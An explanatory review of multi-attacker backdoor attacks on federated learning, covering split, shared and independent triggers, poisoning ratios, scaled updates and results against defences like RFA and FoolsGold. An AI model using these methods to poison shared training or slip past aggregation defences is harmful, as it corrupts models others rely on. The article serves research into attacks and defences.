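# Shared and Independent Triggers in Backdoor Attacks by Several Participants

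## Backdoors in shared training and how several attackers can arrange their triggers

A backdoor is behaviour that someone plants in a machine learning model during training. When an input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger, the model gives the answer the attacker wants. On other inputs it behaves normally, so routine testing does not expose the backdoor. Backdoors are easier to plant when many contributors take part in training, because no single party sees everything that goes into the model. Shared training also allows several attackers to act at once. They may all use one trigger, divide a trigger among themselves, or each choose a trigger independently. Researchers disagree over whether coordination helps attackers beyond the advantage of having more of them. The answer affects which patterns defenders need to test for.

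### What a backdoor does and how researchers measure it

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) gave an early and still familiar example of a backdoor attack. They used 8,612 images of US traffic signs, divided into stop, speed-limit and warning signs. They added copies of stop-sign images to the training set, with a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note at the bottom of each sign, and labelled those copies as speed-limit signs. The resulting detector classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on unmarked signs was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a detector trained without the altered copies. When they stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, the detector classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

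The yellow square is the trigger, and "speed limit" is the target label. The 89.3% is the clean accuracy, which is the accuracy on inputs without a trigger. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test inputs from other classes that the model assigns to the target label when they carry the trigger. The 90.3% is an ASR for only one of those classes, stop signs.

The restriction to other classes is needed because images that already belong to the target class can count as successes even when the attack fails. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, tried ordinary data poisoning with "bird" as the target label on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The attack failed completely but still scored 10%, because a tenth of the images were birds. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *DBA*, the paper that introduced the split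 trigger, removed images of the target class before measuring success.

Triggers can take forms other than stickers. Gu and colleagues also got a single bright pixel to work on handwritten digits, while Bagdasaryan and colleagues used features that already occur in photographs, such as green paint on a car. *Beyond Corner Patches* (2026) used an image-editing model to add sunglasses to people's faces. Two attackers who each choose a natural feature may well pick ones that overlap, which will rarely happen if each scatters random pixels.

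### A federated round, and training on pooled data

In federated learning the contributors, or clients, keep their data and send only model updates. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, set out the usual procedure, federated averaging, with mobile phones in mind. At the start of a round a server picks some clients at random and sends them the current model, which is a long list of numbers, its weights. Each selected client trains that model on its own data and sends back the result. The server then averages what it receives. If w is the old model, Δₖ the change client k made, nₖ the number of examples client k holds, and n the total over the m selected clients, the new model is

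w′ = w + (n₁/n)Δ₁ + (n₂/n)Δ₂ + … + (nₘ/n)Δₘ

Attack experiments often give each client an equal weight, 1/m, instead of weighting clients by data size. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) points out that weighting by data size is itself a weakness, because a compromised client can increase its influence by overstating how much data it has.

The alternative is to collect everyone's samples in one place and train on the lot. For a pooled dataset that contains several triggers, Li, He and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere*, write the quantity that training tries to minimise as a sum of losses, a loss being a measure of the model's error:

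loss on clean samples + loss on samples with trigger 1 + … + loss on samples with trigger m

Training lowers the whole sum together, so the model learns its ordinary task and m backdoor tasks side by side.

Federated and pooled training are equivalent in one special case, when every client takes part and each uses all its data to take a single gradient descent step (a step in the direction in which its loss falls fastest). The weighted average of those steps is exactly the step that pooled training would take, as McMahan and colleagues show, because the overall loss is the weighted average of the clients' losses. A second local step breaks this equivalence because each client then computes its gradient at its own altered model, and the clients' models drift apart before the server averages them. Before that averaging, an attacker can train heavily on its trigger in isolation, but the resulting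 backdoor then has to survive the averaging. In pooled training, the attacker's samples are mixed with everyone else's, and the model is fitted to all of them together. A finding about several attackers on pooled data may therefore not hold in federated learning, and vice versa.

The two settings also give attackers different powers. Someone who contributes to a pooled dataset controls some samples and perhaps their labels, and whoever trains the model can inspect both. A malicious client controls its data, its training procedure and the update it submits, and the server never sees the data.

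### Five ways to arrange the triggers

A trigger G might consist of four pieces, such as four coloured bars in the corner of an image. Researchers compare arrangements that differ in what each attacker trains on and how much the attackers must coordinate.

| Arrangement | What each attacker trains on | Target label | What the attackers must agree on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared complete trigger | All of G | The same | The pattern and the label |
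| Split trigger | One piece of G | The same | The pattern, the label and who takes which piece |
| Jointly optimised trigger | A pattern that the attackers compute together | Usually the same | A procedure, and often an exchange of results during training |
| Independent triggers, one target | A complete pattern of its own | The same | Nothing; the labels happen to match |
| Independent triggers, different targets | A complete pattern of its own | Its own | Nothing |

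With a split trigger, each attacker sees only its own piece, but the test image normally carries all of G. Independent attackers don't plan a combined pattern, and each cares about the ASR of its own trigger.

Triggers are independent if the attackers chose them without coordinating, which can't be determined from the patterns alone. In *Act in Collusion* (2024), clients under one plan receive white blocks in different places, each with a different target label. Someone who saw only the finished model could mistake them for attackers working separately. The clients in *Multi-Target Federated Backdoor Attack Based on Feature Aggregation* (2025) go further and jointly train a set of triggers, one for each class, so they coordinate closely on design but share no single target. *Infighting in the Dark* (2024) studies separate attackers, up to five in its CIFAR-10 tests, who each introduce a trigger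 into the same federated model.

The independence of attackers in experiments is also somewhat artificial. Li and colleagues imitate separate adversaries by assigning triggers from a pool to non-overlapping groups of samples, and they note that one adversary could do the same alone. Datta, Martinovic and colleagues (2021), in *Widen The Backdoor To Let More Attackers In*, generate a random pixel pattern for each attacker so that the patterns do not collide, but real attackers who were strangers to each other would have nobody to arrange this for them.

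Attackers can share only a target label or only a trigger, and they may also agree on timing. In one version of the 2020 experiments on handwritten digits, the four attackers insert their pieces in rounds 12, 14, 16 and 18, and in another all of them take part in every round. Clients in a real system usually cannot arrange this, because the server picks who takes part in each round. *SoK* (Lian, Zeng and Wang, 2026), a survey with its own experiments, uses 100 clients, four of them controlled by attackers, and draws ten per round in its main setting. By simple counting, about 35% of such rounds contain at least one attacker, and all four attackers are drawn together in about one round in 18,700.

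Finally, attackers may coordinate the updates they send. In the experiments of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, when the server selects several compromised clients at once, those clients divide the work so that their updates add up to a single backdoored model. Lian and colleagues list several later attacks that use one complete trigger and coordinate only the updates. "Collusion" covers all of these cases, so a claim that collusion helps is hard to interpret without knowing what the attackers agreed on.

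### A linear example

A toy calculation shows why agreement on the trigger could matter. Suppose ten clients take part in a round, each with a share of one tenth, and the model scores the target label by adding up the weights of the features present in the input. Each attacker adds 1 to the weight of its trigger feature, and the benign clients leave that weight unchanged.

One attacker moves the averaged weight by 1/10 = 0.1. Four attackers with the same trigger move it by 4/10 = 0.4, while four with non-overlapping triggers produce four separate changes of 0.1. If the true class leads the target label by 0.3 on a typical image, the shared trigger overcomes that lead but no independent trigger does, even though both groups put in the same effort.

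Suppose four attackers each train on the whole of G and spread a total of 1 evenly over its four pieces, 0.25 to each. Together they leave 4 × 0.25/10 = 0.1 on every piece. If each attacker instead puts its full 1 on a different piece, every piece again ends up with 0.1. In both cases, an image with all of G gets 0.4 and an image with one piece gets 0.1. So in a linear model, splitting the trigger neither helps nor hurts, provided each attacker has the same total, a condition that many published comparisons do not meet. Any real difference between a shared and a split trigger must come from unequal totals or from the nonlinearity of networks.

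Averaging weights works acceptably in deep networks because all clients start the round from the same model. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of digit classifiers on separate sets of 600 images and averaged their weights. The averaged model had a lower loss on the full training set than either original model if both had started from the same random weights, but it performed badly if they had started from different ones. Even with a common start, real networks differ from the toy sum in at least three ways.

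Saturation is one limit on the benefit of coordination. If the true class leads by only 0.05, a weight of 0.1 is enough to change the answer, and raising it to 0.4 changes no more answers. ASR cannot exceed 100%, so an experiment in which a lone attacker succeeds almost every time can show almost no benefit from coordination. Training also slows down. Once the model confidently gives the target label for a trigger, the loss on those samples is close to zero, and the next attacker who trains on that trigger can add little.

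Triggers that share no pixels can still activate the same features inside the network. Attackers with the same target label may then help each other by accident, while those with different labels compete to tie the shared features to their own label. The evidence from pooled data is mixed. Datta and colleagues found that each attacker's ASR fell as the number of attackers grew. Li and colleagues found that ten types of trigger could largely coexist, though some overwrote others and some activated a backdoor planted with a different trigger.

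The toy model's most generous assumption is that benign clients don't change the trigger weight. In practice, their updates gradually weaken the backdoor. Bagdasaryan and colleagues report that averaging cancels most of a single poisoned contribution and that the joint model soon loses the backdoor. In their tests, a backdoor tied to cars in front of a striped wall outlasted one tied to green cars. They suspect that green cars are closer to the benign clients' data, so ordinary training overwrites that backdoor sooner. In the toy sum, four pushes of 0.1 have the same effect whether they arrive together or in four separate rounds, but if every benign round removes some of the weight, spreading the pushes over many rounds leaves less behind.

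### Why an attacker might choose either course

Because the contributions are summed, attackers who share a trigger build up one backdoor together and can renew it as benign updates erode it. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) says that several malicious clients can embed a backdoor gradually over many rounds, while a single client has to inject more poisoned data to have an effect. According to the paper, this makes the single client easier to detect, and its backdoor may fade once other clients' training overwrites it. This supports using more attackers but only indirectly supports a shared trigger, since four attackers with four triggers also divide the work, although each trigger is then renewed by only one attacker.

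Coordination takes effort, though, and how much depends heavily on the kind. Lian and colleagues separate agreement before training from exchange during it. Attackers can agree on a common pattern, or on who takes which piece, with one message in advance. To compute a trigger together or match updates round by round, they need a side channel that stays open, and they must be available at the same time. Independent attackers avoid this effort and keep their own aims. Working independently may be the only option for attackers who do not know of one another or who want different wrong answers.

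Attackers who coordinate may also be easier to detect. Benign clients hold different data, so their updates vary, while clients who pursue the same poisoning goal tend to send similar updates. *A Survey on Vulnerability of Federated Learning* (Xie, Hu and colleagues, 2023) describes FoolsGold, a defence that reduces the influence of clients whose updates look too similar. Splitting the trigger might make the attackers' updates less alike, since each attacker trains on a different piece, but they all still train the model towards the same target label.

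## The distributed backdoor attack of 2020: one trigger split among several clients

Xie and colleagues introduced the idea of splitting a trigger among attackers, which they called the distributed backdoor attack, or DBA. Earlier attacks on federated learning gave every malicious client the same complete pattern, which Xie and colleagues argued failed to exploit how federated learning works. If a server can build a good model from scattered data, it might also build a working trigger from scattered pieces. They reported that it does, and that the resulting backdoor is stronger, lasts longer and passes defences more easily than one planted using the complete trigger. Many later attacks build on that result, and papers on defences often use DBA as a standard test. However, the main experiments supporting the result compared three or four attackers with one.

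### Four bars, four tasks and two schedules

Three of the tasks use images, which come from MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet (200 classes). The trigger consists of four short white bars in a two-by-two grid in the top left corner. Each bar is four pixels wide and one pixel high on MNIST, and six pixels wide on CIFAR-10. Each of four attackers adds its own bar to some of its training images and relabels them as the target, which is "2" for MNIST, "bird" for CIFAR-10 and "bullfrog" for Tiny ImageNet. The main test uses all four bars.

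The fourth task is to predict loan status from the records of Lending Club, a US lender, with each state's records assigned to one client. Three attackers split a trigger of six features that have little effect on a clean model's predictions. Each attacker sets two of these features to values slightly above their usual maximum.

The image data are spread unevenly over 100 clients, and ten clients take part in each round. An attacker poisons 20 of the 64 images in each training batch on MNIST and Tiny ImageNet, 5 of 64 on CIFAR-10, and 10 of 64 records on the loan data. In the repeated attack on images, poisoning starts only after the model has converged, because poisoning from the beginning kept the model's accuracy on clean data low.

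Xie and colleagues used two schedules. In the repeated attack, all the attackers take part in every round, and benign clients fill the remaining places. In the one-off attack, each attacker takes part once and multiplies its update before sending it. The server in these tests averages ten updates and applies a tenth of that average, so an ordinary update moves the model by a hundredth of the change the client made. Multiplying the update by 100 cancels this, and the attacker's model practically replaces the shared one. The attackers take turns because the model's ordinary accuracy collapsed when they all sent scaled updates in the same round. On MNIST, the lone attacker injects the full trigger in the same round as the last of the four DBA attackers.

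The repeated attack shows how easily a backdoor takes hold while poisoning continues. Only the one-off attack can show whether the backdoor persists, because every update after the last injection is benign.

### Strength, persistence and single pieces

In the repeated attack, DBA had a higher ASR than the lone attacker on all four tasks. The same was true when Xie and colleagues replaced the bars with the letters of a logo or a pair of glasses cut into four parts. In the one-off attack, both DBA and the lone attacker reached a high ASR straight after the injection. On MNIST, DBA's ASR was still 89% after 50 rounds, while the lone attacker's was 21%. On CIFAR-10, the lone attacker's ASR dropped at first and then slowly rose, which Xie and colleagues attributed to the high learning rate of the benign clients.

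They also tested each bar separately. In models attacked with DBA, the full trigger worked better than any single bar and lasted longer, although it had never appeared in anyone's training data. In models attacked with the full trigger, the single bars did little. Heat maps of the image regions behind a prediction were consistent with this. The model still classified a handwritten 4 with one bar as a 4, but it classified a 4 with all four bars as a 2, and the map highlighted the area around the trigger. Similar maps for an 8 and a 5 bring the total to three examples, too few to show how often a single bar works.

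The model could produce this result without having learned the four bars as a unit. In the previous section's linear example, which involves no such learning, each piece fails alone but the four together overcome the true class's lead. Tests with two or three bars would help distinguish a learned unit from a sum of separate effects, but Lian and colleagues found no such test in any of the nineteen studies of coordinated backdoors they reviewed.

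The position of the bars also affected the attack. When Xie and colleagues moved them to the four corners of the image, ASR was low both immediately and later. They suspected that a convolutional network, which processes an image in small neighbourhoods, could not connect pieces so far apart. With no gap between the bars, the attack still succeeded on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, but the backdoor faded sooner. Later studies mostly kept the compact grid.

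### Equal pixels, unequal attackers

To keep the comparison fair, Xie and colleagues matched the total number of trigger pixels, with DBA using 96.4% to 99.2% as many as the lone attacker, depending on the task. But each DBA attacker puts only a quarter of the trigger on an image, so four attackers can mark four times as many images with the same number of pixels. They also send four times as many updates. The table gives the figures for the one-off attack on MNIST, calculated from the stated poisoning ratios. Its last column describes an extra comparison from the appendix.

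| | DBA | One attacker, main comparison | One attacker, appendix comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Injections | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Marked images per batch of 64 | 20 | 20 | 5 |
| Trigger pixels per marked image | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| Marked images per batch, summed over injections | 80 | 20 | 20 |
| Trigger pixels per batch, summed over injections | 320 | 320 | 320 |

In the repeated attack, the four DBA attackers make up 40% of the clients in every round, while the lone attacker makes up 10%. In the linear example, this difference alone gives DBA a fourfold advantage on a fully marked image (0.4 against 0.1), even though splitting the trigger has no effect there.

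Xie and colleagues did not compare their distributed attack with one in which four attackers all use the complete trigger, although a footnote in their paper points out that an attack with the full trigger can also use several clients.

The appendix partly addresses this with tests in which the lone attacker injected as many times as the DBA attackers did, but with fewer poisoned samples each time. In one version, it poisoned a smaller share of each batch, and DBA did better on MNIST and the loan data but worse on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. In the other, it kept the original share but used only a quarter of its data for each injection, and DBA's backdoor lasted longer on all three image tasks.

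In the first version, an attacker using the complete trigger did better on the two harder image tasks, with the same number of injections and marked pixels but only a quarter as many marked images. This result fits poorly with the claim that splitting the trigger helps. Xie and colleagues suggested that repeated scaling has a larger effect on complex networks like those used for these tasks. But the DBA attackers also sent four scaled updates, so this does little to explain why the lone attacker gained more from them.

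They added that the setting was "not a totally fair comparison", because the lone attacker could attack several times while each DBA attacker attacked only once. That objection makes sense when measuring what one client can achieve in one appearance. Equal injections make for a fairer test of whether splitting the trigger helps, but DBA still had more marked images, and its attackers drew on four clients' data, which probably covered a wider mix of classes. When Lian and colleagues re-ran the one-off setting on CIFAR-10 in 2026, a lone attacker who injected four times came within 6.1 points of four attackers with the complete trigger.

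### The original defence tests

Xie and colleagues tested the repeated attack against two defences, RFA and FoolsGold. RFA replaces the server's average with an approximate geometric median so that outlying updates count for less, while FoolsGold is the similarity-based defence mentioned earlier. They left out the one-off attack because its scaled updates are easier to detect.

Under RFA, the lone attacker failed on Tiny ImageNet for at least 80 rounds, while DBA succeeded. DBA also reached a much higher ASR on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and on the loan data the lone attacker needed over 20 more rounds to catch up. A possible explanation is that the DBA attackers' updates were closer to the median that RFA computed. On MNIST, their average distance from it was between 1.03 and 1.48, compared with 2.57 for the lone attacker.

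Splitting may well contribute to this, since training on a smaller pattern could change the model less. But four attackers among ten clients can also pull the median towards themselves, which one attacker can hardly do. On the loan data, the distances were 0.71 to 0.75 for DBA and 0.81 for the lone attacker, each with a spread of about 0.5. These differences are too small to explain much.

The FoolsGold results suggest more clearly that DBA did better because it had more attackers. On MNIST, DBA reached 91.55% in round 30 and the lone attacker only 2.91%. FoolsGold had given the lone attacker an average weight of 1.00, the maximum, so down-weighting does not explain its failure. The four DBA attackers had a total weight of 3.98. On CIFAR-10, three of the four DBA attackers received lower weights (0.26, 0.32 and 0.37) than the lone attacker's 0.79, but the four together had 1.82. Xie and colleagues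 attributed DBA's success to this larger sum. Splitting the trigger might also have helped, since four attackers with the complete trigger might have been penalised more heavily for sending similar updates, but nobody had measured that.

The appendix also tests Multi-Krum and Bulyan, two rules that discard updates far from the rest. The lone attacker failed on every task under both rules. DBA did better on CIFAR-10 under both rules and on Tiny ImageNet under Multi-Krum, but it again used three or four attackers rather than one.

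### Fourteen clients and every combination of pieces

Later researchers largely accepted that splitting the trigger worked and tried to fix its weaknesses. In *Beyond Traditional Threats*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) addressed one of these, that the backdoor fades once poisoning stops. Their full combination backdoor attack (FCBA) gives each malicious client a different selection of the four pieces. There are four single pieces, six pairs and four sets of three, so the attack needs 14 clients. In general, m pieces require 2ᵐ − 2 clients, because the empty set and the complete trigger are left out. The idea was that training on several pieces at once would teach the model how the pieces relate to each other.

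The baseline was DBA with four clients, and both attacks used one-off injections. After 120 benign rounds, the ASR with the full trigger was:

| Task | FCBA, 14 clients | DBA, 4 clients |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.5% | 64.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| GTSRB (German traffic signs, 16 classes) | 57.8% | 0.95% |

Liu and colleagues compared FCBA with DBA using the same total number of trigger pixels but different numbers of attackers. On MNIST, each of the 14 FCBA clients marked 3 images per batch with two pieces on average, for a total of 3 × 2 × 14 = 84 pieces. Each of the four DBA clients marked 21 images with one piece, for a total of 21 × 1 × 4 = 84. DBA thus had twice as many marked images, but FCBA had 14 injections to DBA's four, so it is hard to say which attack the comparison favours.

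They tested whether the additional injections explained the result. In two control runs, they gave DBA 14 injections, first from its original four clients and then from 14 clients, while keeping the total number of pixels the same. They concluded that spreading the poison over more injections made the backdoor last longer and that the combinations also helped, but that the effect of using more clients was uncertain. Some of FCBA's lead in the table therefore probably comes from the number of injections. The run with 14 DBA clients is a fairer test of combinations against single pieces, but it cannot show whether splitting the trigger is better than keeping it whole, because no run gave the complete trigger to all 14 clients.

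### Attackers who are absent or defect

A split trigger depends on every piece reaching the model. If the server never selects one of the attackers, or one doesn't cooperate, that attacker's piece is missing from training but still appears in the test. SSRDBA, an attack from 2025, deals with this through overlapping shares. The name refers to secret sharing, a cryptographic technique for dividing a secret so that a large enough group of holders can recover it without the rest.

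Lian and colleagues describe the scheme as assigning pieces of the trigger in a circle. With four pieces and two per attacker, the first attacker takes pieces 1 and 2, the second takes 2 and 3, the third takes 3 and 4, and the fourth takes 4 and 1. Every piece has two holders, so any three attackers cover the whole trigger. More generally, if n attackers each hold m neighbouring pieces out of n, any n − m + 1 attackers cover the whole trigger.

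An attacker who defects may harm the scheme more than one who stays away, because a defector can train the model on something else, which competes with the backdoor for the model's capacity. Overlapping shares keep the trigger complete in either case, but they don't prevent a defector from competing for capacity.

In the linear example, overlap changes where the weight goes but not the total. If the fourth attacker is missing, the four pieces get 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0 with separate pieces, and 0.05, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.05 with overlapping shares. Both add up to 0.3, so any benefit to the full trigger must come from how a real network responds to a missing piece. Three attackers who each use the complete trigger would also produce 0.3 and leave no piece out, so the problem that SSRDBA solves arises only because the attackers split the trigger.

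According to Lian and colleagues, the 2020 paper's comparison matched the size of the trigger but not the number of attackers, and the paper did not test how long the backdoor lasts under benign updates alone. In its smaller settings, every client took part in every round, so the problem of attackers being absent under random selection did not arise.

### Adaptive pieces and fractals

The number of malicious clients FCBA needs grows quickly with the number of trigger pieces, and nine pieces would require 2⁹ − 2 = 510. *SADBA*, a 2025 paper by Feng, Lai and colleagues on a "self-adaptive" version of the attack, dropped the rule of one client per combination. Its method spreads the combinations evenly over however many attackers are available, from DBA's number up to FCBA's. It also chooses a position for the trigger on each image, selects the images that contribute most to the backdoor, and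 has attackers compare their progress during training so that slower ones can catch up. The method requires far more coordination than DBA.

The baselines were DBA, FCBA and an attack that plants the complete trigger through scaled updates. Feng and colleagues reported an ASR 29.7% higher on average than earlier methods with a 14.3% smaller share of malicious clients. They also reported that the minimum share of attackers fell by up to 98.2% for a nine-piece trigger. Going from 510 clients to nine is a 98.2% reduction, so the figure seems to reflect the two counting rules rather than a measured gain in strength.

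The number of attackers can range from DBA's to FCBA's, but the method changes so many other things that even a comparison with equal numbers would not isolate the effect of splitting the trigger. Better placement or choice of images might help attackers with a complete trigger just as much.

Wang, Shen and Lam (2025), in *Unveiling Hidden Threats*, started from almost the opposite view to the DBA paper's. They regarded splitting the trigger as a weakness, because each piece affects the model less than the whole trigger and attackers must poison more data to compensate. They therefore based their trigger on the Koch curve, a fractal whose parts are smaller copies of the whole, so that each piece would keep more of the trigger's strength. They compared it with DBA and two other kinds of distributed trigger, with 10 malicious clients out of 100 on CIFAR-10 and 15 out of 100 on ImageNet.

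The CIFAR-10 table lists the same share of malicious clients for all four methods, so here the attackers do appear to be matched. The fractal version reached an ASR of 92.3% with 1,120 poisoned samples, and DBA reached 78.5% with 1,795. Elsewhere, however, Wang and colleagues give 1,250 samples for the same 92.3%. They also say that the fractal version needs only 62.4% of the samples DBA requires for an ASR of 90%. That percentage is 1,120 divided by 1,795, but DBA's ASR with 1,795 samples was well below 90%.

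Even if the result is correct, it shows only that one way of designing the pieces works better than another. The experiment included neither a lone attacker nor a group with an undivided trigger, so it could not test the premise that splitting the trigger weakens the attack. The 2020 experiments were equally unable to test the premise that splitting strengthens it. Lian and colleagues checked all nineteen studies and found none that compared a split trigger with the complete one when used by the same attackers.

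## The matched experiment of 2026: separating extra attackers from the split trigger

Lian and colleagues gave the same four attackers either the complete trigger or one piece each, and compared both groups with a lone attacker who had the complete trigger. The 2020 paper and its successors had not made this comparison. Across 875 training runs, the extra attackers accounted for most of the advantage that earlier papers had credited to splitting the trigger. Splitting usually had a smaller effect, and whether it helped or hurt depended on where the pieces lay in the image and how long the attackers trained.

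### What nineteen earlier studies compared

The November 2026 preprint begins with an audit of published attacks in which several clients plant a backdoor together. Lian and colleagues kept fifteen studies from a search of three databases and added four by following citations and known methods. Fourteen of the nineteen split a trigger in some form. The other five coordinate differently, for example by sharing one complete trigger and adjusting the updates.

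None of these studies gave a split trigger and a complete one to the same attackers, and those that matched anything usually matched the trigger. The SSRDBA paper, for instance, equalised trigger size, so its method, which gives attackers overlapping shares of the trigger, used seven attackers to DBA's twelve on two tasks and nine to DBA's sixteen on a third. The attack that a paper proposes has therefore not always had the advantage of more attackers.

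Twelve of the studies did not measure ASR after the attackers had left, so they cannot support a claim about persistence. Only two measured the ASR of single pieces of the trigger, and both compared the split trigger with fewer attackers using the complete one.

The audit itself has gaps. Its search relied on a few fixed phrases, and Lian and colleagues could not get the full text of eight relevant reports. Language models did the first screening. Lian and colleagues checked every decision to include a study, but no second person repeated that screening.

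At least one matched design is outside the nineteen. In *EmInspector*, Qian, Wu and colleagues (2024) gave a group of malicious clients either one common trigger or one piece each, with the pieces together forming that same trigger. They studied federated self-supervised learning, in which clients train on unlabelled images and the model outputs a numerical description of an image instead of a class. A backdoor there has to shift that description towards the target class instead of attaching a label, so the results may not carry over to ordinary classifiers.

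### The attacker budget

To say what "the same attackers" means, Lian and colleagues define an attacker budget with five parts:

- the number of attackers
- U, the number of malicious updates they submit
- P, the number of poisoned samples behind those updates
- Ω, the total weight of those updates in the server's averages
- Q, the total number of trigger pixels on the poisoned samples

Two attacks are update-matched if they have the same U, P and Ω, and pixel-matched if they have the same U and Q. A split-trigger attack and a complete-trigger attack cannot be matched in both ways, because each poisoned image in the split attack carries only a quarter of the trigger. With the same number of poisoned samples, the split attack uses a quarter as many trigger pixels. To equalize the pixel counts, the attackers with the complete trigger have to poison a quarter as many samples.

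In federated learning, update matching probably reflects a real attacker's limits better than pixel matching does. The server never sees the training images, so the attacker can easily add pixels to them, but each extra update requires the server to select a compromised client again. Pixel matching is still a useful check because it shows whether a split trigger does worse only because each image carries less of it.

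The attack in the main experiment lasts 200 rounds. With ten of the 100 clients sampled per round, each client takes part in 200 × 10/100 = 20 rounds on average, so one attacker sends about 20 malicious updates and four attackers send about 80. Each update has a weight of one tenth, which gives an average total weight of 2 for the lone attacker and 8 for the four, out of 200 for all clients. Because the sampling is random, the lone attacker's count varies with a standard deviation of about four updates.

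### The arms of the experiment

The main experiment has four arms, as a clinical trial would:

- In arm A, one attacker uses the complete trigger and the other three clients train honestly.
- In arm B, all four attackers use the complete trigger.
- In arm C, each of the four uses only its own piece, as in DBA.
- In arm D, each uses two neighbouring pieces, as in SSRDBA.

B minus A gives the resource effect, and C minus B gives the composition effect. D minus C shows what overlapping pieces add. Another arm, B-q4, gives all four attackers the complete trigger but only a quarter of the poisoned samples, so it matches C in total trigger pixels.

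The table gives an approximate budget for CIFAR-10, assuming that each client holds the average of 500 images, or about eight batches. Attackers mark five images per batch and go through their data six times per update, so each update uses about 240 marked images, counting repeats. The complete trigger has 24 pixels.

| | A | B | C | D | B-q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
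| Malicious updates | 20 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Total weight | 2 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Marked images | 4,800 | 19,200 | 19,200 | 19,200 | 4,800 |
| Trigger pixels per image | 24 | 24 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| Total trigger pixels | 115,200 | 460,800 | 115,200 | 230,400 | 115,200 |

A and C have the same total number of pixels, but C has four times as many updates and marked images. Xie and colleagues made essentially this comparison in 2020. The only row it matches is the pixel total, which matters least to an attacker.

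Lian and colleagues trained a small convolutional network (CNN) and a network without convolutions (MLP) on both MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing), and two larger convolutional networks, ResNet-18 and VGG-11, on CIFAR-10. Training started from a clean model, the attackers did not scale their updates, and the trigger was DBA's compact grid of four bars.

All arms used the same clients, data and sampling sequence, so B, C and D had the same number of updates in the same rounds. In a second version of the experiment, the attackers joined every round of a 20-round window, so four attackers again submitted 80 updates. In both versions, the attackers then left, and 100 benign rounds followed. Lian and colleagues repeated every arm with five random seeds, which set the data split, the choice of attackers and the sampling.

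### Extra attackers account for most of the gain

The table gives the average ASR of the complete trigger under random sampling with no defence. In each cell, the first figure was measured at the end of the attack and the second 100 benign rounds later.

| Task and network | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, MLP | 86.7 → 81.6 | 99.3 → 97.5 | 100.0 → 100.0 | 100.0 → 100.0 |
| MNIST, CNN | 41.5 → 18.4 | 92.0 → 67.3 | 36.0 → 29.0 | 78.8 → 64.2 |
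| Fashion-MNIST, MLP | 63.9 → 62.3 | 97.8 → 96.1 | 99.4 → 98.2 | 99.9 → 99.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST, CNN | 29.9 → 19.0 | 94.4 → 79.3 | 40.6 → 25.3 | 94.3 → 79.6 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 51.5 → 17.2 | 87.0 → 53.2 | 86.4 → 43.6 | 88.4 → 56.6 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-11 | 46.3 → 23.7 | 81.1 → 60.8 | 75.4 → 44.3 | 82.4 → 58.8 |

In the ResNet-18 row, the older comparison is misleading because it combines the effect of adding attackers with the effect of splitting the trigger. At the end of the attack, four attackers with one piece each are 34.9 points ahead of a lone attacker with the whole trigger, but four attackers with the whole trigger are 35.5 points ahead of the same lone attacker. The 34.9-point lead is therefore the sum of a resource effect of +35.5 and a composition effect of −0.6. After 100 benign rounds, the split attack leads by 26.4 points, with a resource effect of +36.0 and a composition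 effect of −9.6.

Lian and colleagues measured the resource effect in 30 settings, including some with GTSRB traffic signs and some with 14 attackers. It was positive in every seed of every setting, with averages ranging from 7.5 to 83.4 points. The smallest average came from the MLP on MNIST with forced participation, where the lone attacker already reached about 92% and had little room to improve. The largest came from comparing 14 attackers with one. With four attackers, the highest average was 64.6 points, for the CNN on Fashion-MNIST, where individual seeds ranged from 44.6 to 91.4.

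The composition effect ranged from −16.5 to +18.5 points in the settings where, according to Lian and colleagues, both arms had the same tuning budget. Splitting the trigger helped on the MLPs, by 0.2 to 12.5 points. On CIFAR-10 with the compact trigger, splitting made little difference on ResNet-18 during the attack, but the split backdoor faded faster afterward. On VGG-11, the split backdoor did worse in every seed, both during the attack and afterward.

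Matching pixels changes part of the results. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, C beat B-q4 in every seed at the end of the attack, by 5.8 points on average. After another 100 rounds, C trailed by 1.5 points on average, with seeds ranging from −15.0 to +5.4. A researcher who matched pixels and measured only during the attack could therefore report in good faith that splitting the trigger helps.

Overlapping pieces did better than separate ones. After the benign rounds on CIFAR-10, D retained 10 to 14 points more than C and persisted about as well as B while using half as many pixels. Overlap was originally meant to keep an absent attacker's piece in training. That cannot explain this result, because the chance that the server never samples a given client in 200 rounds is 0.9²⁰⁰, less than one in a billion. Overlap seems to help even when every piece reaches the model many times, perhaps because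 each marked image carries a stronger signal.

### How long the attackers train

In the table above, the composition effect looks large on the two CNNs. At the end of the attack, C trails B by 56.1 points on MNIST and 53.8 on Fashion-MNIST. Lian and colleagues traced these gaps to how many times the attackers go through their data before sending an update.

They had chosen the number of passes using arm B alone, as the smallest of 2, 4 and 6 at which B reached 90% ASR in a trial run. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST this gave two passes, which was enough for attackers with the whole 16-pixel trigger but often too few for those with a four-pixel bar. The split attack tended to work or fail outright. In the ten runs of C with the CNN on MNIST, counting both kinds of participation, the full trigger reached 80% ASR in three, and few runs were close to the average of 36%.

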